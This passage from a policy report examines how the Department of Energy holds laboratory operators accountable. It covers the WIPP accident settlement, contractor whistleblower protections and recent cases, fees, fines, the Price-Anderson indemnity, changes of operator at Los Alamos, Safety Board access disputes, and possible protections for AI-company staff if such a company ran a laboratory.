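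The largest item was $34 million for roads used to carry waste to WIPP. Another $26 million went to things the department itself owned or would run: $12 million for roads at Los Alamos, $10 million for the laboratory's water system and $4 million for an emergency centre near WIPP. The remaining $14 million covered storm-water controls and monitoring, emergency training and outside reviews of both sites.

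Both contractors signed the settlement, which resolved the state's claims against them, but the Department of Energy agreed to fund the projects. Its *Certificate of Completion for Settlement Agreement and Stipulated Final Order No. HWB-14-21* (2017) includes the payment memos for the $34 million in road repairs. The money came from the department's environmental clean-up budget, with Congress's approval. Federal taxpayers therefore paid for both the settlement and the recovery, while the companies mainly lost fees they had hoped to earn.

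### One laboratory's mistake or a wider failure

James Conca, a scientist who advised on nuclear waste, told the Los Angeles Times that the accident was "a mistake by an individual" and that taking 90 per cent of Los Alamos's profit would not fix anything. New Mexico's environment secretary, Ryan Flynn, placed much of the blame on the laboratory as a whole, according to Fox News.

There is good evidence for blaming the laboratory. It had received the right advice, agreed to follow it and then issued a procedure that contradicted it. Most of the missed reviews were inside the laboratory, so they could also have been missed in an organisation with no outside contractors. A single chemist reading the procedure would probably have caught the problem.

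But one person's error does not explain why the laboratory kept using the procedure for more than a year, or why contaminated air escaped from WIPP. EnergySolutions relied on the laboratory to write a safe procedure. The laboratory took the Central Characterization Project's silence as a sign that nothing was wrong, while the project relied on records that still described the absorbent as clay. WIPP's operator relied on the certification when it buried the drums, and the federal field offices did not make sure that the laboratory's procedures were safe. The leaking dampers at WIPP were a separate failure that would have let contamination out whatever caused a drum to burst.

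The laboratory's mistake started the accident, but dividing the work between organisations made it easier for the mistake to spread. More reviewers might not have helped, because the procedure already had several and none of them was responsible for checking whether the mixture could burn. The inspector general therefore recommended reviews by people with a background in chemistry, and told the laboratory to make sure procedure writers received the specialists' papers.

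The inspector general also advised the laboratory to consider telling the certifiers and the Difficult Waste Team before it issued any change to its waste procedures, so that they could check whether WIPP could still accept the waste. The Energy Secretary ordered a plan to move the clean-up of old waste at Los Alamos from NNSA to the Office of Environmental Management, which already oversaw WIPP. The move would put one office in charge of the waste from treatment to burial.

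## Whistleblower protection for laboratory employees

When an operator does not report a problem, federal overseers depend on its employees to speak up. Those employees risk being dismissed by the operator, which is a private company. The main federal whistleblowing law, the Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989, covers only federal employees. According to the Department of Energy's *DOE Contractor Employee Protection Program* (2019), the department set up its own programme in 1992 because its contractor employees far outnumber its federal ones. In the same year, Congress extended the whistleblower section of the Energy Reorganization Act to the department's contractors and raised its filing deadline from 30 to 180 days (Department of Labor, *Legislative History of the Energy Reorganization Act, 42 U.S.C. § 5851*, 1992).

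### Five routes

Contractor employees now have five main ways to challenge retaliation.

| Route | What it protects | Deadline | Who decides | Burden of proof | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Energy programme (10 CFR Part 708) | Reporting a substantial violation of law, a substantial and specific danger, fraud, or gross mismanagement or waste; refusing illegal or dangerous work | 90 days | The department's Office of Hearings and Appeals | Employee shows the disclosure contributed to the retaliation; employer must then prove it would have acted anyway | Reinstatement, back pay, legal costs |
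| Energy Reorganization Act (42 U.S.C. 5851) | Reporting nuclear safety violations; refusing to take part in them | 180 days | Department of Labor, or a federal court if it takes over a year | Same | Reinstatement, back pay, damages, legal costs |
| General contractor law (41 U.S.C. 4712) | Reporting gross mismanagement or waste, abuse of authority, danger to the public, or a violation of law related to a federal contract | 3 years | Head of the agency, after an inspector general investigates; then a federal court | Same | Reinstatement, back pay, damages, legal costs |
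| False Claims Act | Trying to expose or stop fraud against the government | 3 years for retaliation | Federal court | Employee proves retaliation; many courts require proof that it would not otherwise have happened | Reinstatement, double back pay, other losses, legal costs |
| Classified disclosure programme (10 U.S.C. 6242) | Giving approved recipients evidence of a violation of law, gross mismanagement or waste, abuse of authority, or a false statement to Congress | None in the statute | Secretary of Energy, after the Office of Hearings and Appeals investigates | None in the statute | An order to the contractor to undo the reprisal |

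The burden of proof in the first three routes favours employees, who need only show that the disclosure probably played some part in the employer's decision. The employer must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a demanding standard, that it would have made the same decision without the disclosure.

The department's own programme, Part 708 of the Code of Federal Regulations (*DOE Contractor Employee Protection Program*), protects reports to the employer, a higher-tier contractor, Congress or a federal official who oversees the site, but not to the press. The employee files a complaint with the federal field office responsible for the contract, and the employer receives a copy that names the employee. The field office can dismiss the complaint without an investigation, for example because it is late or frivolous. The office is not fully independent, because it works with the operator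 every day and contributes to its yearly score, but the employee can appeal to the Office of Hearings and Appeals.

The Energy Reorganization Act covers only nuclear safety. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), part of the Department of Labor, investigates complaints first. Either side can then request a hearing before a department judge and appeal to the department's review board, and an employee who has no final decision after 365 days can go to federal court, according to OSHA. The Act does not cover contractors in the naval reactor programme, which come under a separate executive order cited in OSHA's *Energy Reorganization Act (ERA)*.

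Section 4712 applies to contractors across the government and gives employees much longer to file. Under the U.S. Code (2025), the head of the agency has 30 days to decide after receiving the inspector general's report. Congress created the law as a four-year pilot but removed the time limit in December 2016, as a note in the U.S. Code shows. The department granted relief under the law in September 2026, although GAO's website still describes the pilot as expired.

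The False Claims Act also gives employees a financial reason to come forward, because those who sue under it can keep 15 to 30 per cent of any money recovered. This helps only when there is fraud, which a dangerous experiment may not involve.

The fifth route is for staff in the department's defence work who need to disclose classified information. Under the U.S. Code's *Whistleblower protection program*, they may disclose it to the responsible congressional committees, committee staff with the right clearance, the department's inspector general, the FBI or another body approved by the Secretary. They must get guidance from the inspector general first. Unlike Part 708 and section 4712, the statute does not list danger to the public as a separate ground. An employee who knows of a classified hazard that breaks no rule would have to argue that it amounts to gross mismanagement, or report it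 to a cleared federal official under another route.

The department will normally dismiss a Part 708 complaint if the employee has sought a remedy for the same events under another law. Part 708 also excludes anyone who improperly disclosed classified information while making a whistleblower report.

### A complaint at the Idaho site

Addam Pack won a Part 708 case in May 2026. He was a safety manager at the Idaho National Laboratory site for Kiewit Nuclear Solutions, a subcontractor building a facility to handle spent nuclear fuel. According to the Department of Energy's *In the Matter of Addam Pack* (2026), he looked for proof that workers who wore respirators had passed the required medical checks and fit tests, and found none. He also measured high noise levels and concluded that the company had to enrol workers in a hearing protection programme once their eight-hour average exposure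 reached 85 decibels.

Pack told his managers in November 2024. A colleague who disagreed with him about the noise rules warned that yearly hearing tests would have "very significant" costs across Kiewit. In December Pack sent managers a departmental policy that supported his position. A senior safety manager, Rusty Brown, replied, "No more debate. Start following direction." Brown also wrote that the department's safety rule did not apply at the site, though he later testified that it did.

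In March 2025 Pack reported his concerns to the company's safety hotline. Kiewit had recently told him he would get a raise, but on 4 April it dismissed him, citing a lack of work. His complaint then went through these steps:

1. On 27 May 2025, 53 days after his dismissal, he filed with the department's Naval Reactors Laboratory Field Office.
2. On 14 July the Office of Hearings and Appeals appointed an investigator, who interviewed witnesses and wrote a report.
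3. On 5 November the Office appointed an administrative judge. Kiewit asked her to dismiss the whole case, but she removed only one claim.
4. Both sides demanded documents from each other, and the judge partly granted both requests.
5. In February 2026 she held a three-day hearing by video.
6. On 8 May she ruled for Pack, just over 11 months after he had filed.

Pack had to prove only that he reasonably believed Kiewit had broken the rules, not that it had. The judge found that the five months between Pack's first report and his dismissal were short enough to suggest a connection. Kiewit's president, who decided to dismiss him, had relied on managers who knew about the reports.

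Kiewit then had to show that it would have dismissed Pack anyway. It said Pack had turned down other jobs, but it produced no written offers, and the work he had been doing continued after he left. The judge also thought the cost of hearing tests gave Kiewit a strong motive to silence him.

The judge left back pay and possible reinstatement for a later order. Pack had also asked for an independent official to reform Kiewit's safety culture and for the removal of managers involved in the retaliation. The judge said she could not grant these requests because Part 708 only allowed her to restore Pack to the position he would have been in without the retaliation. A successful complaint can therefore restore an employee's job without fixing the problem the employee reported.

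### Other recent cases

Micheal Ramirez, a radiation control technician at Los Alamos, lost his case against Triad, the laboratory's operator. He said Triad had dismissed him for criticising his supervisor's response to two contamination incidents in January 2024. In the Department of Energy's *In the Matter of Micheal Daniel Ramirez* (2026), the judge preferred the accounts of another technician and the contaminated worker to Ramirez's. Ramirez claimed that the supervisor had been asked to come immediately, but the judge found that nobody had asked this. Colleagues had also complained about Ramirez's behaviour, which he denied. He filed the case in May 2025 and received the decision in August 2026.

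Stephen Christopher's case took much longer. In October 2019 he joined TFE, a subcontractor that managed records at WIPP. He soon told managers that the company had been destroying records without showing that it had federal approval. He went to the inspector general that December and told his managers on 8 January 2020 that he had done so. TFE put him on leave the next day and later dismissed him.

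The inspector general did not issue a report until June 2026, six and a half years after Christopher first made contact. The report found that TFE had retaliated, and the Department of Energy ruled that September that he was entitled to relief (*In the Matter of Stephen Christopher*, 2026). The ruling took 72 days, although the statute allows 30. Section 4712 lets an employee go to court if the agency has not acted within about seven months, but the employee then has to pay for a lawsuit.

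Some complaints never reach an investigator. In March 2026, a worker filed a Part 708 complaint with the Thomas Jefferson laboratory's federal site office, which dismissed it, and the worker appealed (Department of Energy, 2026). The Department of Energy (2026) considered another appeal over a complaint also filed in March 2026, with the Livermore field office.

These cases are too few to give a success rate. The Office of Hearings and Appeals numbers its cases by type and year, and the numbers on these decisions go no higher than six, which suggests that few employees reach a hearing. However, the inspector general's office opened 45 retaliation investigations in the 2025 fiscal year, up from five the year before, according to NOTUS's *Inspectors General Are Seeing More Whistleblower Retaliation Cases Under Trump*. This could mean more retaliation, more willingness to complain or a change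 in which cases the office accepts.

### GAO's 2016 review and the reforms

GAO's *Whistleblower Protections Need Strengthening* (2016) drew on 87 whistleblower case files and interviews with officials at ten of the department's largest sites. It found that employees would struggle to use Part 708 without a lawyer. In one case, the department dismissed a complaint as too vague. The employee gave more detail on appeal, but the department treated the added detail as a new version of events and rejected the appeal.

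The department had issued only two violation notices for retaliation in 20 years. It also relied on contractors to judge whether their own employees felt free to speak. Some of the contractors' surveys had response rates of about 5 per cent, which contractor officials partly blamed on fears about anonymity. A leader of GAO's review said in the Center for Public Integrity's *Nuclear weapons contractors repeatedly stifle whistleblowers, auditors say* that "the contractor should not be assessing themselves." One contractor employee allegedly lost her job for cooperating with GAO.

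GAO made six recommendations and now counts four as implemented. Since January 2017 the Department of Energy has had clear authority to fine contractors for retaliating against employees who raise nuclear safety concerns. Its enforcement office must now check Labor Department complaints and court decisions every quarter for cases it should pursue. In 2019 the department also revised Part 708 and its order on employee concerns programmes, which take complaints outside the normal chain of command.

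The department's other changes were weaker. GAO had asked it to define a "chilled" workplace, where staff are afraid to speak up, and to say how it would hold contractors responsible for one. GAO accepted the revised policy, though it mostly cites powers the department already had. The department has only partly adopted independent checks on whether employees feel free to raise concerns, and it never fully assessed how contractors had adopted section 4712.

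In May 2026 the Department of Energy tried to put an expiry date on Part 708, its whistleblower programme. Under the department's *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026), the programme would have ended after one year, on 13 July 2027, unless the department extended it. The department gave several security rules five years and exempted its main nuclear safety rules, partly because losing them could make it harder to attract contractors.

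The department withdrew the rule on 9 July 2026 after objections, but an identical proposal was still pending, according to Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026). If Part 708 expired, employees would lose the only one of the five routes that the department can abolish by itself. The other four would remain because Congress created them by statute.

### Three earlier disputes

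Los Alamos hired Glenn Walp and Steven Doran in 2002 to investigate theft and fraud. They reported that employees had misused laboratory money and that managers were obstructing the investigation. The laboratory dismissed both men that November. The Department of Energy's inspector general called the dismissals "incomprehensible". The University of California, then the operator, rehired both men as advisers and later paid Walp more than $900,000 to settle his claim. The laboratory's director resigned, and the affair contributed to the department's decision to open the University's contract to competition.

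Walter Tamosaitis, a senior engineer for the contractor URS, worked on a plant to treat radioactive waste at Hanford. In 2010 he warned that its tanks might not mix the waste safely. URS removed him from the project, gave him a basement office with little to do and laid him off in 2013. He complained to the Labor Department under the Energy Reorganization Act, then went to federal court when the department had not decided within a year. A trial judge ruled against him, but an appeals court revived his claim against URS and held that he had a right to a jury trial. URS settled in 2015 for $4.1 million without admitting wrongdoing.

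Tamosaitis and two colleagues had also brought a False Claims Act case over the plant. In 2016 Bechtel and AECOM, which had bought URS, settled it for $125 million. His experience shows the value of routes outside the department, although he still waited five years for a settlement.

James Doyle, a political scientist at Los Alamos, published an article in 2013 arguing for the abolition of nuclear weapons. The laboratory's reviewers first cleared it, but officials later said it contained classified information. The laboratory ended his employment in July 2014 and called it a layoff. Doyle's case fits the whistleblower laws poorly, because he had published an opinion rather than reported a violation. An AI researcher who argued publicly that a government laboratory should stop building more capable models would have the same problem.

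### Legal costs and security clearances

A contractor can often charge its legal costs to the government, while an employee who loses under Part 708 pays their own. This gives the contractor less reason to settle early and lets it outlast most individuals. After GAO's review, the department advised its contracting officials that a contractor is not necessarily entitled to reimbursement even if it wins, according to FEDweek. Procurement law generally stops a contractor from charging the government for its defence if the case ends in an order against it. A settlement usually avoids such an order, so officials have to decide whether the government should pay.

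The Department of Energy has published the *Part 708 Pro Se Guide* to help employees who have no lawyer. It includes a sample complaint and witness list. Even so, an employee in a case like Pack's has to exchange documents, question witnesses and write legal arguments against a company's lawyers.

Losing a security clearance can be as damaging as dismissal, because most weapons work requires one. The department decides whether to suspend a clearance, but operators report concerns that can lead it to do so. Federal law forbids revoking a clearance as a reprisal. But in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a board hearing appeals of federal dismissals could not review the reasons for denying a clearance, and courts have been reluctant to do so since. The clearance decision that made a dismissal possible may therefore receive much less scrutiny than the dismissal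 itself.

### Employees of AI companies

In September 2025, California passed SB 53, the first major state law to protect AI safety whistleblowers. It bars developers of the most powerful models from punishing a covered employee for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a violation of the law, or about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel and give monthly updates to employees who use it.

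The burden of proof is the same as under Part 708, but the new protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who came across a serious problem while doing other work might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. That law protects reports of legal violations, but much AI development breaks no specific law even if it is dangerous.

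The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect employees nationwide who report violations of federal law, failures to deal with substantial and specific dangers, or security weaknesses that could let someone steal an AI system. Employees would complain to the Labor Department and could go to federal court after 180 days. They could win reinstatement and double back pay, and employment contracts could not waive these rights.

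Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and told them in its paperwork that they could lose shares they had already earned if they refused. After a public outcry, OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's shares and would not enforce the terms. A company cannot lawfully use such an agreement to stop employees from reporting a crime to the authorities, but the threat of losing a large part of their wealth could still keep people quiet.

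### If an AI company became a laboratory operator

Staff at an AI company that took over a Department of Energy laboratory would gain protection under Part 708 and section 4712, which cover all employees, including those of subcontractors. They could report gross waste and mismanagement as well as catastrophic risks, and their contracts could not waive their rights under section 4712. Those who exposed fraud could also share in any money the government recovered. The Energy Reorganization Act would add little, because AI hazards are not normally nuclear.

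Laboratory employees would lose some freedom to speak publicly. An employee of a private AI company can criticise its safety practices in the press, within the limits of trade secrecy and any contract. If the government classified the laboratory's models and methods, an employee could face prosecution for describing them to a journalist. Employees might also lose state protections such as SB 53, because newer state laws often do not apply on land under exclusive federal jurisdiction.

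Employees could lose bargaining power too. A researcher who objects to one company's conduct can often move to a rival, but if the government concentrated frontier AI work in a single laboratory, dismissal or the loss of a clearance could end a career in the field. If the department had ordered work that an employee thought dangerous, its officials would also have a conflict of interest in deciding that employee's Part 708 complaint. Access to a federal court would therefore matter more than in an ordinary dispute with the operator.

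The protection would also depend on how clearly the government defined its safety requirements. Pack could point to an 85-decibel limit and a written policy on how to apply it. An AI researcher who thought a model was unsafe to train would have a weaker case without a comparable rule, and might struggle to show that the danger was "substantial and specific". If the department put its testing and security requirements into binding regulations, an employee could report a skipped test without having to prove that the model was dangerous.

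## How the government holds an operator to account

The Department of Energy can cut an operator's fee, fine it or replace it. Auditors, inspectors and an independent safety board look for problems, and state regulators enforce state environmental laws. But the government promises to pay the damages if an operator causes a nuclear accident, which removes much of the pressure that lawsuits put on an ordinary company.

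### Fees and fines

A low yearly score reduces the operator's award fee. For serious safety or security failures, the department's standard contract clause also lets it cut the fee the operator has already earned. The cut is 26 to 100 per cent for the worst failures, 11 to 25 per cent for less serious ones, and up to 10 per cent for the mildest.

These cuts deter an operator only if it cares about the fee. The National Research Council's *Managing for High-Quality Science and Engineering at the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2013) investigated scientists' fears that bigger fees would distort research decisions. It found no evidence of this, and senior NNSA managers told the study committee that the award fee did not much motivate the laboratories. That was reassuring about the science, but it also suggests that losing the fee is a mild punishment.

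In 1988, Congress gave the department the power to fine operators for nuclear safety violations. The limit was $100,000 per violation per day, and inflation adjustments have since raised it above $200,000. The law exempted seven operators by name, including the University of California at Los Alamos and Battelle at Pacific Northwest. Six were non-profits, and the seventh was AT&T, which ran Sandia without a fee. The department could still cite these operators for violations, but it could not collect fines from them. Supporters of the exemption argued that such institutions ran laboratories as a public service and might leave if the work put their own money at risk.

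In 2005 Congress replaced the exemption with a cap on fines, which applies to contracts signed after that August. The cap covers only non-profit operators, whose fines may not exceed the fees they receive under the contract in a year. If Triad, which operates Los Alamos, counts as non-profit under this law, its cap would be about $51 million, based on its 2025 fee.

The Department of Energy's penalties at Los Alamos have not come close to the cap. After the lapses in criticality safety and the radiation release at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP), the department cut fees instead of imposing fines, so the power to fine as well as cut fees has added little.

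### The Price-Anderson indemnity

An indemnity is a promise to pay someone else's liabilities. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 because companies did not want to risk ruin by working with nuclear material. For the department's contractors, it works as follows:

1. People harmed by a nuclear accident sue the operator.
2. If the operator is liable or settles with the department's approval, the government pays the damages and legal costs.
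3. The government's promise covers up to $10 billion per accident, a limit that Congress set in 2005 and that rises with inflation.

The indemnity also covers subcontractors and suppliers. It applies even if the operator was grossly negligent or acted wilfully, and courts may not award punitive damages that the government would have to pay. In 2024 Congress extended the scheme to the end of 2065.

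In 1990, landowners near Rocky Flats, a Colorado plant that made plutonium pits, sued its former operators, Dow Chemical and Rockwell, over contamination. The companies settled in 2016 for $375 million, which the government paid. But Rockwell itself paid an $18.5 million fine after pleading guilty in 1992 to environmental crimes at the plant.

There is a good case for the indemnity. An organisation would be reckless to run a plutonium plant for $50 million a year if one accident could cost it billions. Victims also need someone who can pay, and many operators are companies with few assets. But the indemnity removes a strong financial reason to prevent accidents, and no private insurer inspects the plant and charges more for bad practice. Congress created the 1988 fines partly to make up for this. A non-profit operator's maximum fine is small by comparison. Triad's would be about half of 1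 per cent of the $10 billion the government promises to cover.

### Three operators at Los Alamos

The government's most drastic response is to replace the operator, which it has done twice at Los Alamos. In 2003 the Energy Secretary, Spencer Abraham, opened the University of California's contract to competition, citing "systemic management failures". He let the existing contract run until it expired, to avoid disruption. The University won the new contract as part of Los Alamos National Security (LANS), with Bechtel and two other companies. The University's president told the Los Angeles Times that it would provide the science and its partners would handle matters such as security, finance and personnel.

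The fee rose sharply because NNSA wanted to attract industrial bidders. The National Research Council estimated that higher fees, a state tax that the University had not had to pay, pension contributions and other changes cost roughly $100 million a year. That was about 6 per cent of what the department gave Los Alamos for science and engineering in fiscal 2010.

LANS could have kept the laboratory until 2026, but NNSA cut its contract short. The request for new bids called for a "security conscious culture" (Montoya Bryan, 2018, *New $2.5B contract awarded to manage nuclear weapons lab*). ExchangeMonitor reported that NNSA first proposed a maximum fee of $30 million a year, then raised it to $50 million after companies objected. Triad won the contract with a team that included commercial firms such as Fluor.

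| | University of California alone | LANS | Triad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 1943 to 2006 | 2006 to 2018 | Since 2018 |
| Type | Public university | University and for-profit companies | Two universities and a non-profit |
| Yearly fee | Under $10 million | About $60 million | About $51 million in 2025 |
| Stated aim | Public service | Better safety, security and business management | Stronger safety and security culture |
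| Main failures | Lost track of classified media; 2004 shutdown | PF-4 pause; WIPP drum | Contamination, water spills and glovebox fires at PF-4 |

Triad has avoided a failure as costly as the WIPP release, and in October 2024 NNSA announced that the laboratory had completed its first new pit for the stockpile in more than a decade. But *Federal safety board raises concerns about glove box fire at Los Alamos* (Horwath, 2026) reports that a glovebox fire at PF-4 in June 2026 was the fourth preventable one since 2023. Most of the building's gloveboxes lack the automatic fire suppression they are supposed to have.

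The problems of the LANS years are hard to attribute to profit. The University was a partner in all three arrangements, and most of the staff and buildings stayed the same. The fee, taxes, pensions and plutonium workload all changed along with the operator. The government also began to look harder at some problems, so a longer list of known violations does not prove that the laboratory became more dangerous.

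The other weapons laboratories provide a limited comparison. Livermore switched in 2007 to a consortium with nearly the same partners as LANS and has kept that operator without a failure on the scale of the PF-4 pause, though it does much less plutonium work. The National Research Council found that many of the management complaints at Los Alamos and Livermore were also common at Sandia, which had not changed operators, and concluded that the new contracts had not caused those complaints.

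Few organisations can do the job, which also weakens the threat of replacement. In 2005 the University's main rival was a team led by Lockheed Martin, which already ran Sandia. Philip Coyle, a former deputy director of Livermore, warned that a Lockheed win would give one corporation "a monopoly over the design and engineering of complete nuclear warheads". NNSA received only four acceptable bids for the 2018 contract, and the University of Texas approved about $4.5 million just to compete. When the department took waste clean-up away from LANS that year, the job went to a venture that included BWX Technologies, one of LANS's partners.

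### Audits, inspections and the Inspector General

As a first check, the department expects the operator to find, report and fix its own problems through what the department calls a contractor assurance system. Federal staff then decide how far to trust the results.

In 2026 GAO examined how the Office of Environmental Management holds its contractors to account. The office spends about 95 per cent of its roughly $8 billion budget on contractors, according to ExchangeMonitor's *GAO finds gaps in EM oversight of contractor performance*. Its Hanford and Idaho field offices had rated their contractors' systems "effective", but GAO found that neither had defined the word or set criteria for it. The Los Alamos field office had not reached a conclusion. All three field offices reported recurring problems and examples of poor performance, but GAO found that the Office of Environmental Management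 had not used its contracts to hold contractors accountable for them.

For years the department also relied on operators to audit most of their own spending and check whether the costs were allowable. In 2021 its inspector general announced a move to independent audits, because the operators' internal auditors were judging claims on which their employers depended.

The Department of Energy's Office of Enterprise Assessments inspects safety and security and does not answer to the officials who run the programmes. In August 2026 a new departmental order, *Independent Oversight Program* (2026), limited what the office may examine. Inspectors may not repeat work that federal or contractor staff did in the previous 12 months or plan to do in the next 12. They also "shall not duplicate any effort which is subject to Contractor Assurance Systems". Since an assurance system is supposed to cover most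 of what an operator does, a strict reading would leave inspectors very little to examine. But the order also requires them to evaluate the assurance systems and lets them pursue serious doubts about earlier assessments, so its effect will depend on how officials interpret it.

The inspector general can investigate anyone at the department or its contractors and publish the findings, but cannot impose a fine or order a change. The office's independence depends partly on its head being hard to remove for political reasons. President Trump dismissed 17 inspectors general at the start of his second term, according to Government Executive (2026). One was the Energy Department's, Teri Donaldson. Sarah Nelson now performs the duties of the post, according to the Department of Energy's *Sarah Nelson*.

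### The Safety Board

Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board in 1988 because the Department of Energy was regulating its own weapons plants. The Board can investigate, hold hearings, demand reports and make recommendations. The Energy Secretary must answer a recommendation in writing, as The Spokesman-Review explains, but may reject it. The Board cannot fine an operator or shut down a building.

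The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board should have five members, but it has lacked a quorum since January 2025. Patricia Lee has been its only member since October 2025, and her term ends in October 2027, according to the American Nuclear Society's *DNFSB’s Summers ends board tenure, extending agency’s loss of quorum* (2025). The Board's technical staff still work and can still require reports from the Department of Energy, because the departing chair delegated that power. But GAO warned that with one member the Board would be unable to issue recommendations or hold hearings. The White House had still not nominated enough members when critics of the department met for the briefing described in the Arms Control Association's *The Erosion of Independent Health and Safety Oversight* (2026).

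The Board has also been losing access to information. The law requires the Secretary to give the Board "prompt and unfettered access" to whatever it considers necessary. The Secretary may refuse only people who lack a security clearance or do not need the access for their duties. The department tried to narrow this access in 2018. Insurance Journal (2018) reported that Board staff then had trouble getting documents about PF-4 and a worker's complaint at Los Alamos, although the department denied changing its approach to safety. Congress later directed the two agencies to write an agreement on access, which they signed in 2022.

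On 10 March 2026 senior department officials issued a memorandum asserting that the Secretary could refuse access to the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board by deciding that a matter lay outside the Board's jurisdiction. The Board replied in an April letter that the law left this judgement to the Board (Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, 2026). It also rejected some officials' argument that the department did not have to respond while the Board lacked a quorum. In July the Board told Congress that the department had explicitly denied eight requests in six months, and called its access problems "the most significant in its history" (Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, 2026).

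The Board could not complete a review of electrical testers at the Pantex plant, where a stray current could reach a nuclear explosive. NNSA also withheld the technical reviews behind two permanent exemptions from nuclear safety rules at Pantex. The department missed the deadline for its yearly criticality safety report, whose earlier editions had revealed the shortage of specialists at Los Alamos.

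NNSA said that some of the meetings and papers were internal or concerned decisions it had not yet made. The statute contains no exception for drafts, though officials do need room to discuss them frankly. The Board can do little about this except complain to Congress.

A state can do more, and its power does not depend on the operating contract or the department's goodwill. On 4 December 2026 New Mexico moved to revoke WIPP's hazardous waste permit, saying that 2,600 drums of waste at Los Alamos posed a significant risk (Montoya Bryan, *New Mexico says 2,600 drums of radioactive waste at US lab*). But closing WIPP would also hurt operators at other sites who had done nothing wrong, because waste would pile up there.

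### Too little oversight and too much paperwork

Outside reviewers have criticised the department's management of its laboratories for decades, but they have disagreed about the remedy.

In 1995, a task force led by Robert Galvin, a former head of Motorola, blamed Congress and the Department of Energy for micromanaging the laboratories. It proposed handing them to non-profit corporations with independent boards, but Congress did not take up the idea.

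In 2013 the National Research Council found that the relationship between NNSA and its laboratories was "becoming dysfunctional". Officials who distrusted the laboratories checked more details, which left staff less time for research and made them more cautious about experiments. Scientists had to get approval to work from home, take a computer off the site or buy office supplies. The council nevertheless favoured keeping private operators.

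A congressional panel led by Norman Augustine, a former head of Lockheed Martin, and Admiral Richard Mies concluded in 2014 that making NNSA semi-autonomous had failed. It wanted the Energy Secretary to take direct charge of the weapons programme. It also wanted to replace award fees with fixed fees, because it thought yearly scoring encouraged box-ticking and strained the relationship between the government and the laboratories' operators.

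In 2015, a separate commission on all of the department's laboratories counted more than 50 reviews over four decades, many of which had raised the same problems. It thought the department and the laboratories had both damaged trust. It argued that the department should give the laboratories more freedom, and that the laboratories should be more open about how they used it. The National Academies and the National Academy of Public Administration then jointly tracked NNSA's reforms. In later reports, they found that relations with the laboratories had improved, but that NNSA lacked good measures of whether the reforms were working.

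GAO has instead stressed that officials have not controlled costs and schedules well enough. This is largely why it has listed the department's contract management as at high risk of waste and mismanagement since 1990.

The department can require too many approvals and still oversee safety too little, because an official who approves orders for office supplies is not checking whether a plutonium worker has read the limits on a glovebox. At Y-12, federal staff knew about the broken equipment but did not step in. The department could therefore cut many approvals without losing much safety, if it kept enough inspectors and let them see what they needed.

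In March 2025 the Department of Energy raised the limit for delegated approval of laboratory construction projects from $50 million to $300 million and reduced independent reviews for projects costing up to $1 billion (*Secretary Wright Acts to Remove Red Tape*, 2025). Fox News reported that laboratory leaders had told the Energy Secretary, Chris Wright, that a building could cost them 60 per cent more than it cost a business across the street. Wright accepted that stricter rules made sense for work such as making plutonium pits.

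GAO's *Efforts to Streamline Project Management at National Laboratories and Nuclear Sites* (2026) found that the department's Office of Science had since let laboratory directors approve major steps in 20 projects at nine laboratories. GAO accepted that the changes could save time and money, but warned that fewer reviews could make cost estimates less reliable and let problems go unnoticed for longer. Neither the department nor NNSA had set goals for judging the results. Giving an operator's employees federal approval powers also strengthens the argument that some directors need a constitutional appointment.

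In August 2025 the Department of Energy's Office of Nuclear Energy adopted its own oversight policy for the sites it manages. The *Policy for Federal Oversight and Contractor Assurance Systems* (2025) tells federal staff to use contractors' own findings wherever appropriate. A year later the department made a much larger change, revising its directives under an initiative first known as Project Velocity. Berkeley Lab's *Modernizing DOE Operating Directives Initiative* (2026) reports that the department had revised or cancelled about 58 directives, 34 of them in the laboratory's own contract. Fermilab added several of the new versions to its contract on 18 August, five days after the announcement.

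Senator Patty Murray and Representative Marcy Kaptur, the senior Democrats on the subcommittees that fund the department, suspect that the revision went too far. In a letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), they asked the acting inspector general on 20 November to investigate whether operators had drafted any of the new language and what safety analysis supported it. They said the changes had ended standardised reporting of accidents and injuries, which would make it harder to compare sites.

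Several of the reviews support cutting approvals for ordinary buildings, which answers the complaint about paperwork. They give much less support to withholding documents from the Safety Board or stopping inspectors from checking an operator's own assessments. Federal staffing has also fallen, which makes it harder to rely on fewer, better checks. Newhouse reported that by October 2026 NNSA had lost more staff than it had gained in its recent hiring.

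### Whether federal employees would do better

None of these major reviews recommended that civil servants run the weapons laboratories. The department's one federally run laboratory, the National Energy Technology Laboratory, is a poor comparison to them. It mainly studies fossil fuels and related technology, so it handles no plutonium and holds few secrets. It also relies heavily on support contractors.

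The Army's Dugway Proving Ground in Utah is a better test because its staff worked with a dangerous pathogen. They grew anthrax, killed the spores with radiation and sent the samples to other laboratories for research. In May 2015 a company in Maryland found that its sample could still grow. The Defense Department then tested the 33 batches Dugway had in stock and found live spores in 17. Over about a decade, samples that might have been live had reached nearly 200 laboratories, including some abroad, though nobody is known to have fallen ill.

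Dugway had tested its samples for surviving spores, but it used too little material and often tested too soon, before damaged spores had time to recover. Investigators also found complacency about safety. These failings were much like those at Los Alamos and WIPP, where staff trusted a check that could not catch the mistake, even though Dugway had no private operator with a fee to protect.

The Army Secretary halted work with dangerous germs at nine military laboratories, and Army investigators recommended holding 12 people responsible, including a general who had once commanded Dugway. At a contractor's laboratory, discipline is mainly the operator's job. But because the Army ran Dugway, it could not cut an operator's fee or invite another organisation to take over, and it was investigating itself.

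One federal accident shows that federal employment does not prevent complacency or bad testing. A government that took over a dangerous laboratory would still need inspectors who did not answer to the people running it. A single accident cannot show whether federal or contractor-run laboratories are safer, especially as nobody has compared their accident rates for similar work.

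## AI work at the national laboratories and the proposals to go further

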